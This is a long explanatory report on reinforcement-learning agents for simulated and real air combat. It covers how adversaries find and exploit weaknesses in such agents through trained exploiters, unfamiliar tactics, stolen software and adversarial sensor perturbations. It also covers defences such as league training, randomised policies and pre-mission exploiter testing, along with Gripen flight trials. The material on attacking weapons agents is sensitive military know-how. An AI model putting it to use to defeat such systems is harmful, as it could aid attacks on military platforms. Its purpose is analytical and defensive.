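Komincz, the Dota team and the Go adversary all won by reaching situations that the agents had probably seen too rarely in training to learn a good response. Other human victories had different causes. The audience in the 2018 Dota match gave the agent a bad team, and old chess programs lost because of how people had written them.

It also helped that the agents stayed the same. By contrast, War on the Rocks reports that the developers of the poker program Libratus improved it overnight during a match against professionals. The players sometimes found situations that it played badly, but the developers ran more calculations for those situations, so the players could not rely on finding the same weakness the next day.

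Repeated attempts matter because an average win rate depends on which opponents the agent meets. Suppose there are 1,000 possible styles of play, and an agent always beats 995 of them but always loses to the other five. Against opponents who choose a style at random, it wins 99.5 percent of its games. It has about a 61 percent chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of winning 100 test games in a row, so its developers could easily miss the five styles that beat it.

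Results between strong agents can be just as misleading. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared agents that play the digital card game Legends of Code and Magic. Some were closely matched against each other but were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained specifically to beat it. The researchers trained only one such opponent per agent, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

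An opponent who can keep playing the agent does not need to understand it to beat it. Picking styles at random from 1,000 possible challengers, they would need about 200 games on average to find one that works. A program that learns from near misses might need far fewer. Once they had a winning style, they could win every game until somebody changed the agent.

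## Can air combat agents be beaten by unfamiliar tactics, and what reduces the risk?

An opponent with enough practice could probably find tactics that beat an air combat agent, but hardly anyone has published a direct test. The closest evidence comes from drone chases and a fighting game, where agents that did well against familiar opponents often did badly against unfamiliar ones. Those experiments also give some idea of which defences work.

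### Measuring a weakness

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. If a player commits to a policy and the opponent knows it, the opponent can pick the best possible reply. Exploitability measures how much the opponent gains by doing so. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton thesis, defines it in a way that amounts to this:

exploitability = opponent's average result with the best reply − opponent's average result when both sides play perfectly

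If a win in rock-paper-scissors counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, each side averages 0 when both play perfectly.

| Policy | Opponent's best reply | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Paper, which always wins | 1 |
| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | Paper, which wins half the time and loses a quarter | 0.25 |
| Each move a third of the time | Any move | 0 |

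A policy can have an excellent record and still be very easy to exploit. Suppose that 80 percent of opponents play scissors, 10 percent play rock and 10 percent play paper. A player who always chooses rock averages 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 points per game, while the unexploitable mixture in the bottom row averages 0. Choosing the policy with the better average would therefore mean always playing rock, which loses every game to an opponent who notices the pattern and plays paper.

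Researchers can test an agent for weaknesses by freezing it, training an opponent against it, and counting how often that opponent wins. If the two sides are equal and there are no draws, the opponent should win no more than half the fights on average against an agent that can't be exploited. A much higher win rate proves that the agent has a weakness, but a rate of 50 percent doesn't rule one out. Nobody can calculate the best reply to an agent in a dogfight, so the opponent's training may have missed it.

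### When the best policy depends on the opponent

Rock-paper-scissors is also non-transitive. Rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper, so no move is the strongest. If dogfighting policies behave this way, a tournament winner may still lose to an agent that finished well below it.

Lockheed's results from the AlphaDogfight Trials contain a hint of this. Pope and colleagues report that none of the three policies that flew their agent's aircraft did at least as well as the others in every situation. The aggressive shooter policy did better when it started with a chance to attack, and the policy that tried to get behind its opponent did better from neutral positions.

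The ranking of Lockheed's two shooters also depended on the opponent. Each shooter fought 100 times against each of several versions of the complete agent. Against version 7, the conservative shooter won 29 fights and the aggressive one 21. Against version 11b, the conservative shooter won 18 and the aggressive one 26. This isn't a full cycle, because both versions of the complete agent beat both shooters, and a gap of eight wins in 100 fights could be luck.

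Lockheed therefore tracked its agent's results against each opponent separately. An average over all opponents could have hidden a weakness against one of them. If one opponent kept driving the agent below the altitude limit, for example, the engineers knew they needed a policy with better low-altitude tactics.

### How the human pilot adapted

Banger, the F-16 pilot, lost 5-0 to Heron's agent Falco. He had four fights to study an opponent that could not learn from him, and Behr writes in *AI Pilot Defeats Human in DARPA Fighter Combat Simulation* that Banger changed tactics and survived longer each time.

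Before the fifth fight he told the commentators, "That initial turn is where I lose a lot of life", as quoted by The Next Web. He planned to stay close to Falco but away from its nose. He turned at up to 9 g and descended to 13,000 feet, trying to drag Falco towards the ground, and for a while Falco could not get its gun low enough to shoot. But within seconds Falco was behind him again, and it destroyed his aircraft from just under 3,000 feet away.

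Banger had worked out where he was losing and found something that helped in about ten minutes. But he never got a shot, so surviving longer is weak evidence that he was close to a winning tactic. He also learned from four defeats that would probably have killed him in a real war, leaving other pilots to learn from recordings of his fights, if there were any.

### Tests against unfamiliar opponents

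Few published studies freeze a fighter agent and train an adversary to beat it. In November 2026, *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* still listed self-play against adaptive opponents as future work.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (2023) describes using self-play to train agents for simulated fights in which sensor errors distort what they observe. But self-play does not test how an agent handles unfamiliar tactics, because an opponent that learns alongside it may share its blind spots. KataGo, a Go program that also learned by self-play, beat nearly everyone but lost to an adversary that researchers trained against it.

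A drone experiment gives the clearest warning. Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained one simulated drone to catch another in a net while the other learned to escape. They then tested the pursuer against targets that behaved differently, with 10,000 ten-second chases for each pairing. In the larger of their two arenas, which was 40 metres long and wide, the results were:

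| Pursuer | Caught the trained evader | Caught a hovering target |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 66.5% | 20.7% |
| Simple rule: fly straight at the target | 24.6% | 100% |

The trained pursuer did much better at the hard task but much worse at the easy one, usually running out of time against the hovering target. Gavin and colleagues think it had probably never encountered a target that stayed still, because the evader in training always tried to escape. The pursuer also had no memory, so it could not detect that the target had been hovering for several seconds and would probably continue. But it caught 90.7 percent of hovering targets in an arena 8 metres across, where the walls had often forced the evader to slow down during training.

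This exact failure is unlikely in a dogfight, because a fighter jet can't hover and the teams in the AlphaDogfight Trials practised against an opponent that flew straight and level. The hovering target also only survived, whereas an enemy pilot would need to win. But the experiment shows that an unfamiliar tactic doesn't have to be clever or difficult to fly. The experiment's designers found the problem because they thought to test a target that did nothing.

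### Why an enemy would struggle to find a weakness

Dota 2 players needed 459 public games to beat OpenAI Five for the first time, and they could lose without consequence. An air force that looked for a winning tactic by the same trial and error would lose hundreds of aircraft and pilots. Jets also seldom fight at close range now, so the air force might not get hundreds of attempts in an entire war.

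Secrecy makes an agent's weaknesses harder to find. An enemy who doesn't know which agent is flying, or how its developers trained it, can't easily tell whether a tactic worked because of a weakness or luck. Some of the enemy's pilots will die before they can report what happened, and the survivors may disagree about it.

Physics also limits the odd situations an enemy can create. A pilot can only fly paths that the aircraft's wings and engine allow, whereas a Go player can put a stone on almost any empty point, even one no sensible player would choose. Many strange manoeuvres also waste speed or present an easy target. But an opponent could still surprise an agent by slowing down, flying unusually low or repeatedly refusing to fight.

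A failed probe need not be fatal, either. A pilot could approach, see how the agent responds, and turn away before coming within range of its weapons. Komincz risked only a couple of units in the raids that taught him how to control AlphaStar's army. An enemy might probe the agent with cheap drones and record its responses from a distance.

### Why one weakness could endanger a fleet

Aircraft that carry the same policy have the same weaknesses. Suppose an enemy tactic has a 1 percent chance of working against any given human pilot, and that pilots' weaknesses are independent. If 100 pilots face it, one will lose on average, and there is about a 1 in 2,000 chance that more than five will. If instead 100 aircraft carry identical copies of a policy that has a 1 percent chance of being vulnerable, the average loss is still one, but there is a 1 percent chance of losing all 100. An enemy that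 discovers such a tactic will keep using it.

Human pilots can also share weaknesses, because they learn from the same manuals and instructors. Falco's head-on gun shots worked partly because US training rules stop all pilots from practising them. But pilots differ from each other more than copies of the same AI agent do, and a pilot who hears about a dangerous tactic can start avoiding it that day.

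If an enemy stole the agent's software, secrecy and danger would provide much less protection, because the enemy could run the agent in a simulator and lose millions of fights without losing an aircraft. A working computer from a captured aircraft might be enough, since KataGo's attackers needed only to run its network, not to understand the numbers inside it. The enemy would still face the reality gap, since a tactic that beats the agent in an inaccurate simulator may fail in the air. A simple tactic would be more likely to work in the air than one that depended on exact timing.

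Even without the software, an enemy might build an imitation of the agent by watching it fly. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025), a study of drones that avoid other traffic, argues that an attacker could infer a drone's policy from the unencrypted position and speed reports that aircraft broadcast. Fighters in combat would have good reason not to broadcast theirs, but enemy radar could record their paths. An imitation built from a few recorded fights would probably be crude, especially in situations that didn't arise in those fights.

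An attacker can also deceive the agent's sensors instead of flying in an unusual way. The drone study tested an attack called projected gradient descent, which changes a true reading slightly in the direction that most harms the policy's decision. It repeats this 50 times while keeping the total change small enough to escape notice. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of such attacks, describes how false readings designed for one network can also work against another with a different design. An attacker might therefore be able to prepare the attack using only a rough imitation of the agent's network.

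These attacks assume that the enemy can control quite precisely what the agent observes. Jamming and decoys normally give much cruder control. But the agents that fought a crewed F-16 in 2023 received the F-16's position from the F-16, so those flights did not test how well an agent copes with deception.

### Practising against more opponents

The most obvious remedy is to train the agent against a wider range of opponents, as DeepMind did in AlphaStar's league. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* points out that an agent wastes time on weak opponents if it meets every saved version equally often. The league therefore matched the agent more often with opponents it tended to lose to, a method called prioritised fictitious self-play.

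Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect in simulated chases with three pursuers and one evader. Each side spent half its practice against the newest opponent and half against saved ones. Each saved opponent had a weight of (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the agent's score against it, from 0 to 1. An opponent with ρ = 0.5 therefore had 25 times the weight of one with ρ = 0.9.

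The table shows how often teams of pursuers caught three evaders. The evader that had trained with prioritised opponents, shown in the last column, was the hardest to catch.

| How the pursuers trained | Scripted evader | Self-play evader | Hardest evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a scripted evader | 65.2% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| Plain self-play | 69.3% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| Prioritised past opponents | 88.1% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

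Pursuers trained only against a scripted evader did tolerably well against it but very badly against the hardest evader, where a pursuer crashed in 84 percent of chases. The 88.4 percent in the bottom row is less impressive than it looks, because those pursuers had trained with that evader. But they also caught between 77 and 93 percent of the evaders that had trained in other ways, which is good evidence that they had learned more than how to catch the evader they trained with. Gavin and Bronz did not freeze these pursuers and train a new evader to escape from them, so their exploitability is unknown.

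A second drone study, *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller benefit. It trained one drone to keep another in view while the other tried to slip away. Pursuers that practised against prioritised past opponents did best against evaders trained against past opponents. But pursuers trained by plain self-play did best against self-play evaders and had the highest overall average. Each method had only two training runs, so some of these differences may be due to luck.

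The two studies used similar amounts of practice, roughly four to five billion steps per side. A more likely explanation is that Gavin and Bronz reserved half of the practice for the newest opponent, while Tang and colleagues drew every opponent from a small saved pool. The tasks also differed, so it is too early to conclude that practising against past opponents always makes an agent robust.

Tang and colleagues also flew a pair of their policies on real drones. All ten flights ended without a crash, and the pursuer kept its target in view 64 percent of the time, the same as in simulation. But the two policies had trained together through self-play, so the flights tested whether they worked on real hardware, not whether they could handle unfamiliar tactics.

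*A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022) describes agents that trained against a growing pool of earlier versions, and notes that an agent's win rate against one particular opponent may fall as its overall win rate rises. An air force that trains an agent against varied opponents might therefore get one that handles surprises better but does slightly worse against the enemy's usual tactics.

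### Training an opponent to attack the agent

Saved opponents use only tactics that earlier training has produced. A trained exploiter, like those in AlphaStar's league, searches for new ones. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) describes how the main agent then practises against the exploiter to correct the weaknesses it finds.

This process can make an agent much stronger without making it hard to exploit. *FightLadder* (2024) tested several training methods on the fighting game Street Fighter, and Ding reports the full results in the 2026 thesis. The researchers froze the strongest agent from each method and trained a new opponent against it until that opponent stopped improving. Because the agents learned to play from a particular side of the screen, there are two results for each method:

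| Training method | Exploiter's success rate, agent on left | Exploiter's success rate, agent on right |
|---|---|---|
| Against the built-in computer player only | 99% | 99% |
| Both sides learn at once, newest versions only | 96% | 91% |
| All past opponents equally | 100% | 95% |
| Past opponents weighted by a game-theory calculation | 97% | 88% |
| League with exploiters | 94% | 94% |

The league produced the highest-rated agent, at 1,682, compared with 1,164 for the best right-hand agent trained only against the newest versions. Under the standard formula, a lead of D rating points gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), or about 95 percent here. Yet an exploiter beat the league's left-hand agent 94 percent of the time, almost as often as it beat the left-hand agent from the simpler method. A tournament would therefore have shown a large improvement, even though the league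 made agents barely harder to exploit.

People could also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as a defensive posture with well-timed low kicks, although the agents defended themselves sensibly against some attacks.

These agents were far from superhuman, and the game's built-in computer player was stronger than most of them. A league with much more computing power might do better. In Street Fighter, an exploiter can also practise against an agent for as long as it needs, which an enemy air force could do only with a copy of the agent. The results are therefore a better guide to what happens after the software leaks than in a first encounter.

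An air force can run the same test in a simulator before its enemies do, since it has the agent and doesn't need to risk aircraft. It should train many exploiters from different starting points, because one exploiter's failure to beat the agent may only mean that its search went badly. It should also record how much practice each exploiter needs, since a weakness that takes a billion simulated steps to find is much less urgent than one that a pilot could discover in an afternoon.

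### Making the agent less predictable

Random choices can protect an agent whose opponent has learned its habits. Suppose that an agent can either attack head-on or turn early, and that its opponent must prepare for one or the other. These invented figures give the agent's chance of winning:

| | Opponent prepares for a head-on attack | Opponent prepares for an early turn |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent attacks head-on** | 40% | 80% |
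| **Agent turns early** | 70% | 50% |

If the agent always attacks head-on, an opponent who knows this can hold its chance of winning to 40 percent. If it always turns early, the limit is 50 percent. But if it chooses at random, attacking head-on a third of the time and turning early otherwise, its chance is 60 percent whether the opponent prepares for the head-on attack (40/3 + 2 × 70/3) or the early turn (80/3 + 2 × 50/3). Even an opponent with a stolen copy of the policy can't do better, unless the copy reveals the random choices in advance.

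Randomness helps only when the agent has at least two good options. If an enemy tactic beats both the head-on attack and the early turn, choosing randomly between them doesn't help. An agent that misjudges a whole type of position, as KataGo did, will probably misjudge all its options there.

An air force could also give its aircraft several different policies. A single tactic would then be less likely to defeat the whole fleet, although engineers would have to test every policy for safety. The drone study of false sensor readings offers some evidence for this approach, since a system that switched between policies did slightly better overall than a policy trained to withstand such attacks. But the trained policy had more consistent results in avoiding conflicts with other traffic, so the choice may depend on whether an air force cares more about average performance or about rare disasters.

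### Updating the agent between missions

In a war, engineers could retrain an agent after each mission, so an enemy could not rely on a tactic for long. They would first have to find out what went wrong, which is difficult if the aircraft that faced the tactic never came back. Aircraft would need to transmit their data during the fight, or have other aircraft nearby to record it.

A quick fix may cover only the exact tactic the enemy used. After KataGo's developer trained it to handle known attacks, researchers retrained their adversarial agent and beat KataGo with variations. Updates therefore work best if engineers train adversarial agents against the repaired agent before it flies, to find such variations before the enemy does.

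More training can also make an agent worse against opponents it used to handle. Tang and colleagues saved an evader partway through each of two self-play runs and tested later pursuers against it. By the end of training, the share of time the pursuer kept this evader in view had fallen from 73 to 54 percent in one run and from 71 to 43 percent in the other. Some decline was to be expected because the earlier pursuers had been training against that evader. But the final pursuers kept their newest training partners in view 91 and 79 percent of the time, so a developer who tested only against the latest opponent would have missed the loss. After every update, engineers should repeat the tests against all the old opponents as well as the new one.

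### What a human supervisor could notice

People can sometimes see at once a problem that an agent keeps missing. Go players could see that KataGo's stones were in danger, and anyone watching AlphaStar could tell something was wrong when it pulled its army back to its base for the fourth time. A human supervising air combat agents might likewise notice that an enemy is behaving oddly, or that several aircraft have been lost in the same way.

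A supervisor would rarely have time to act on this during a close fight. In the head-on pass described earlier, the aircraft spent only 1.4 seconds within scoring range. A supervisor on the ground would also depend on a radio link, which an enemy could jam. The safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect its agents immediately, but their job was to prevent accidents, and an agent can get into a losing position while flying safely.

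Supervision would be more useful before a fight starts. A commander who suspects that the enemy has found a weakness can order the aircraft to fire from long range or go home. After losing several aircraft to the same tactic, the commander can keep every aircraft that runs the same policy out of close fights until engineers reproduce the problem in a simulator.

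## Are StarCraft and Dota closer to long-range team combat?

Fighting beyond visual range has more in common with StarCraft and Dota than dogfighting does. Several aircraft on each side must cooperate, neither side sees everything, and a decision can take half a minute to show results. The methods that worked for the games should therefore suit long-range combat quite well. But nobody can build an exact simulator of such a fight without knowing how the enemy's radars, jammers and missiles perform, so a high win rate in a simulator is weaker evidence of what would happen in a real fight.

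### A long-range fight, step by step

*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes an open-source simulator for training agents for long-range air combat. According to the paper, each aircraft must save energy, reach a good position, judge whether a radar contact is reliable enough to act on, ration its missiles, guide the ones it has fired, and evade the enemy's.

When two fighters fly towards each other at 300 metres per second (about 1,080 km/h), the one that detects the other first can choose its height and direction before the other reacts. But searching by radar can reveal the fighter, because the other aircraft can often pick up the beam from further away than the radar can detect it. A pilot may prefer to keep the radar off and use data from a wingman or an early-warning aircraft.

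A missile's range depends on whether its target approaches or flees. Suppose each missile averages 1,000 metres per second and flies for 40 seconds before it becomes too slow to catch a fighter, so that it covers 40 kilometres. (These figures are invented to keep the sums simple.) A target that keeps approaching covers 12 kilometres in that time, so a shot from 52 kilometres can reach it. If the target flees at once, the shot must come from within 28 kilometres. Between those distances, the result depends on what the target does after the launch. A pilot who waits for a closer shot is less likely to waste a missile but may have to dodge one before firing.

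The missile's own radar is small and has a short range, so the launching aircraft has to track the target and send updates until the missile gets close. If the aircraft fires from 50 kilometres and the missile's radar takes over 15 kilometres from the target, the updates must continue for 27 seconds, because the missile and target approach each other at 1,300 metres per second. By then, two jets flying straight towards each other would be only 34 kilometres apart. Pilots therefore turn aside as far as they can while keeping the target on radar. Turning 50 degrees would leave about 37 kilometres between the jets.

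The opponent has probably fired too. A pilot can evade the incoming missile by fleeing, by diving into thicker air that slows it, or by notching, which means flying at right angles to the enemy's radar beam. The radar uses an aircraft's speed towards or away from it to distinguish the aircraft from the ground below, so it struggles to detect one flying straight across its view.

A pilot who evades often has to abandon their own missile. If the pilot stops the updates 10 seconds before the missile's radar takes over, and the target starts a 7 g turn to the side at that moment, the target will by then be nearly 3 kilometres from where the missile is heading, and the missile may never find it.

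### What the fight shares with the games

Long-range air combat is closer to StarCraft than to chess, because so much is hidden. A fighter pilot has to guess whether the opponent has fired, how many missiles it has left, and where its wingman went. Saab, the Swedish company that makes the Gripen fighter, still compares long-range combat to "playing chess in a supersonic with advanced missiles", according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025).

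Resources matter in both StarCraft and air combat, but a pilot can't gather more during a fight as a StarCraft player can. The simulated aircraft in recent research carry four or six missiles each, so an agent that fires them all at long range may have none left when the enemy comes closer.

Decisions in long-range combat also happen at a pace closer to StarCraft's than to a dogfight's. Agents in BVR Sim choose an action every 0.4 seconds, about as often as AlphaStar did on average. At that rate, a 15-minute fight contains 2,250 decisions, compared with about 20,000 in a game of Dota. But the agent still has to look well ahead. By the formula OpenAI used for its Dota agent, a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.4 seconds give a horizon of 0.4 / (1 − 0.99), or 40 seconds, which is barely longer than one missile's flight. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 extends the horizon to almost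 seven minutes.

Teammates also need to share credit, as OpenAI's Dota heroes did through "team spirit". One aircraft may draw the enemy's fire while its wingman scores the hit, and an agent rewarded only for its own hits has no reason to act as bait.

Faster reactions should matter less here than in the final second of a head-on gun attack, because a quarter of a second is a small part of a 27-second wait. A computer's ability to keep track of several aircraft and missiles at once could matter much more.

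### What the games leave out

StarCraft hides units from a player, but the visible ones are almost always what they seem (a few abilities create fake units). Radar is less reliable. An error of 1 degree misplaces a target 60 kilometres away by about a kilometre, but at dogfighting range, say 1 kilometre, it misplaces the target by only 17 metres. Jamming can also hide a target's distance while leaving its direction visible, so the agent would know where to point but not whether a missile could reach the target.

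The enemy's weapons are another unknown. StarCraft's rules give the exact range and damage of every unit, but air forces keep the performance of their missiles secret. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, which summarises a Brazilian doctoral thesis, describes data from real aircraft as scarce, costly and often classified.

A test by Sun and Tan suggests how much such details can matter. They launched a simulated missile at an aircraft 30 kilometres away, using two different steering rules. With the simpler rule, the missile took 36 seconds to arrive and was travelling at 1.35 times the speed of sound. With a rule that first sent it up into thinner air, it took 28 seconds and arrived at 1.71 times the speed of sound. A fighter at 300 metres per second flies 2.4 kilometres in those 8 seconds, so an agent that had learned to dodge the slower missile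 could easily start too late against the faster one. This was a single simulated shot, which Sun and Tan treat only as a rough check of their software.

Sun and Tan also point out that the standard StarCraft tests for teams of agents lack the linked limits on flight, sensors, energy and weapons that shape long-range combat. Their own simulator simplifies radars and missiles and does not fully model electronic warfare, communications, weather, countermeasures or hiding behind terrain.

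### How researchers train a team

Most recent projects split the job into layers, so that the agent doesn't have to learn to fly and to plan at the same time. Lockheed's AlphaDogfight agent did this for a single aircraft. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* extends the idea to teams of F-16s and older A-4s. Three low-level policies handle the manoeuvring. One gets into position behind an enemy, one attacks, and one escapes. A commander policy chooses which of the three each aircraft should use, based on the two nearest enemies and the nearest friendly aircraft.

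The researchers trained the low-level policies first, in four stages. The opponent flew to random points in the first stage and chased the agent in the second. In the third, the agent fought itself, and in the fourth it fought a mixture of the policies from the third stage, a simple form of league training. The last stage helped. In duels between F-16s, the fourth-stage attack policy won 64 percent against its third-stage version, lost 15 percent and drew the rest. The researchers then froze these policies and trained the commander in three-against-three fights.

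Other teams leave the flying to conventional software. In BVR Sim, the policy requests changes of heading, height or speed and decides when to fire, and a flight controller designed for the particular aircraft carries out the changes. The Brazilian project goes further by using a hand-written program to avoid collisions, react to threats and return to base. It uses the policy learned by trial and error only for the engagement itself.

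One part of that project's reward scores the angles between each pair of opposing aircraft. It takes the angle by which the enemy points away from the agent's aircraft, subtracts the angle by which the agent's aircraft points away from the enemy, and divides by 180. If the enemy points 100 degrees away and the agent's aircraft 10, the score is (100 − 10) / 180 = 0.5. The reward averages this score over every pair, so if an aircraft gains 0.5 against both enemies by leaving its wingman at −0.5 against both, the average is zero. A second part rewards a favourable angle more when the aircraft also has a speed advantage.

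In informal tests, agents with individual rewards pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered. Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings of the team-trained agents recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training. Their opinion shows that the behaviour looked sensible, but not that it won. The reward has no term for shooting anyone down or for surviving, and always pointing at the enemy can be dangerous when the enemy has missiles.

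Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, concentrated on the choice of opponents. They kept a pool of up to 50 policies and measured the difficulty D of each one by how often it beat a fixed, hand-written opponent. The chance of meeting a policy was proportional to

e^(−(D − μ)² / 2σ²)

where μ is the current target difficulty and σ controls how far from it an opponent may be. With σ at 0.1, for example, an opponent 0.1 away from the target gets a weight of 0.61, and one 0.3 away gets about 0.01. Whenever the agent won more than half its evaluation fights against the hand-written opponent, μ rose by 0.01, up to a limit of 0.8.

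This gives the agent steadily harder fights. AlphaStar's league instead favoured opponents that the agent itself tended to lose to. D would not distinguish between two policies that are equally good against the hand-written opponent, even if only one of them can beat the agent.

Li and colleagues also made five randomly altered copies of their policy every 20 training fights and tested each copy in 10 fights. If the best copy earned clearly more reward than the original, they moved the original policy partway towards it. Random changes can lead to tactics that small, gradual improvements would not reach.

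*DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a project from the same Chinese institute, used a high-level policy to assign each aircraft a role, such as leader or supporter. Each aircraft kept its role for a fixed period, because agents that could change roles at every step tended to switch back and forth. A second policy then chose one of 12 commands, such as turning 30 degrees, notching or firing.

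All three team projects with layered or pooled training gave part of the network information about the full situation during training, but each aircraft acted only on its own observations. AlphaStar's training used the same method.

### What the win rates measure

The table compares the five simulated set-ups. The last column lists the most important omissions, not all of them.

| Work | Fight | Opponents | Result | Left out |
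|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | 3 v 3 to 10 v 10, close range | Same manoeuvre policies, chosen at random | Won 90% (3 v 3) to 83% (10 v 10) | Missiles |
| Li and colleagues | 2 v 2, four missiles per aircraft | Pool of policies | Won about 90% late in training | Jamming, sensor errors |
| Liu and colleagues | 2 v 2, four missiles per aircraft | Training opponents, then other trained policies | Peak of 87% in training, average of 69.9% afterwards | Jamming, sensor errors |
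| Sun and Tan | 1 v 1, long range | One fixed hand-written opponent | Won 52.8% in the F-16 | Most electronic warfare |
| *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* | 2 v 2, six missiles per aircraft | Hand-written rules | No win rate | Changes of height |

The first row contains the largest team, but its fights are gun battles at close range. The team's opponents had the same flying skills as the agents but picked their manoeuvres at random, with a 70 percent chance of attacking. The results show that the commander chose better than this random selection, but not how it would do against another good commander.

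A single policy trained without layers won none of its fights. However, it also faced strong opponents from the start, without the staged training, so it may have failed for that reason rather than for its lack of layers. A fairer comparison would have trained it in the same four stages.

Both Chinese projects used a battlefield of 200 by 100 kilometres and started the aircraft at a height of 3 kilometres and a speed of 180 metres per second. That is slower than an airliner cruises, and real fighters would normally want to be higher and faster to give their missiles more range. The projects' agents also observed the distance, speed and height of an incoming missile. A real pilot has to guess these, because a warning receiver usually gives only a direction and perhaps the type of radar.

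The drop from 87 to 69.9 percent in Liu and colleagues' results is what we should expect when an agent faces opponents it didn't train against. They matched every trained policy against every other in 200 fights, and their own policy did best. But all the policies were trained in the same simulator, and nobody trained an opponent specifically to beat the winner.

A higher win rate in training can be a bad sign. When Li and colleagues removed the varied opponents, the agent won often during training, which they attribute to it specialising in beating a single strategy.

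Liu and colleagues describe two tactics as emergent, meaning that the agents found them without being rewarded for them. In one recorded fight against a hand-written opponent, the supporter flew straight ahead and drew the enemy's attention while the leader attacked from the side. Later both aircraft fired at the same enemy. The first tactic is a good example of what team training might discover, although one recording can't show how often the agents used it.

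The second tactic had more help. During training, the network also had to predict which enemy to attack, and a formula supplied the correct answer. The formula gave each enemy the score

distance − a × (we have locked on to it) + b × (it has locked on to us) − c × (our missiles already tracking it)

and marked the enemy with the lowest score as the target. The last term pushes both aircraft towards an enemy that a teammate has already shot at. The agents may have learned to combine their fire largely from these answers.

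Sun and Tan's results are less impressive but more informative about transfer. They trained a policy only in the F-16, then used it in four other simulated aircraft for 960 fights each. It won 80 percent of its fights in the F-22, 47 percent in the F-15, 32 percent in the F-4 and 22 percent in the F/A-18. The average of 45.5 percent depended on giving each aircraft its own flight controller. With the F-16's controller in every aircraft, the average was 13.2 percent, and the policy never won in the F-22.

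Separating tactics from flying can make a policy easier to move between aircraft, but it doesn't remove the errors in the radar and missile models that the tactics depend on.

### Helsing's agent on the Gripen E

The German company Helsing trained an agent called Centaur by reinforcement learning, and Saab flew it on a Gripen E in 2025. *AI on wings* (Nilsson, 2025), the slides for a talk by Saab's head of advanced programmes, gives the clearest account of the project. Work began on 1 January, and the first flight was on 28 May. Each week Helsing trained a new version for three or four days, then Saab tested it in a Gripen simulator and sent the results back.

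Each version gained about 30 years of simulated experience. Liu and colleagues trained on 2,500 fights of at most 800 seconds each, or at most 23 days in total. Simulating 30 years in three and a half days requires running about 3,100 times faster than real time. BVR Sim runs a one-on-one fight about 100 times faster than real time on one process, so around 30 copies would be enough. The amount of practice probably doesn't limit these agents.

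Other figures for Centaur's training are hard to compare. GovConExec, citing Helsing's website, reports more than 500,000 flight hours, or 57 years of nonstop flying. A Helsing executive told TWZ that the agent had gained about 50 "equivalent pilot years" in a few hours. If a pilot year means the few hundred hours a pilot flies each year, that total is far less than 500,000 hours.

On the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur faced a Gripen D with a human crew. TWZ reports that the Gripen E's own sensors collected targeting data. This was harder than the 2023 dogfights in the US, where the opponent transmitted its own position to the agent. An early-warning aircraft supported both sides, though Saab switched off the command-and-control data in some runs to see how the agent performed without it. The fights started from different distances, speeds and angles. According to Saab's press release,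 reprinted by Joint Forces as *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), Centaur flew the manoeuvres and signalled to the pilot when to fire.

In his slides, Nilsson answers the question "Who won?" with "50/50…in May". That is vague, though it is more than the US Air Force has published about its dogfights. The flight against the Gripen D took place in June, so the score may describe simulator fights, or Nilsson may have been using the month loosely. He doesn't give the number of fights. If there were ten, a 5-5 result would fit a true win rate anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent. The slide shows two question marks for the score after another 150 years of training.

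Marcus Wandt, a Saab executive and test pilot, told TWZ that it was "not a given" that a pilot would beat an AI-supported opponent. An even score would support that statement, but not his prediction that pilots' chances would shrink quickly.

A deeper problem with scoring these flights is that the missiles were simulated, so a computer model calculated which aircraft would have been hit. If the model overstates a missile's range by 20 percent, the agent will learn to fire too early, and the same model will then count those early shots as hits during real flights. A real flight can reveal errors in the models of the aircraft and its sensors, but not in the model of a missile that nobody launches. This matters less in a gun duel, because the score depends mostly on where the aircraft point.

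### Saab's own agents

In November 2026 Saab announced that it had also flown its own agents on the Gripen E. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that an agent controlled the aircraft in long-range combat scenarios after the agents had spent millions of hours in simulators. The article doesn't name an opponent or give a score.

Saab has only partly disclosed how it trains its agents. It says they use "various AI techniques" and learn from repeated evaluation of their actions against set objectives, which sounds like reinforcement learning. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) adds that Saab's "AI Fighter Pilot Academy" trains reinforcement-learning agents, develops large language models, and can combine the two. Saab has not specified which of these methods produced the agent that flew the long-range scenarios.

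AIN also reports that Saab had been testing its agents in the air for about two years, on tasks including assessing an area, denying it to an enemy, and judging battle damage. Nilsson told journalists on 30 October that the agents were ready for operational use and that only the customer's ability to absorb them was delaying it. He thought this might take "months, or single digits of years". Saab has an obvious interest in saying its agents are ready, and we can't check that claim without results against capable opponents.

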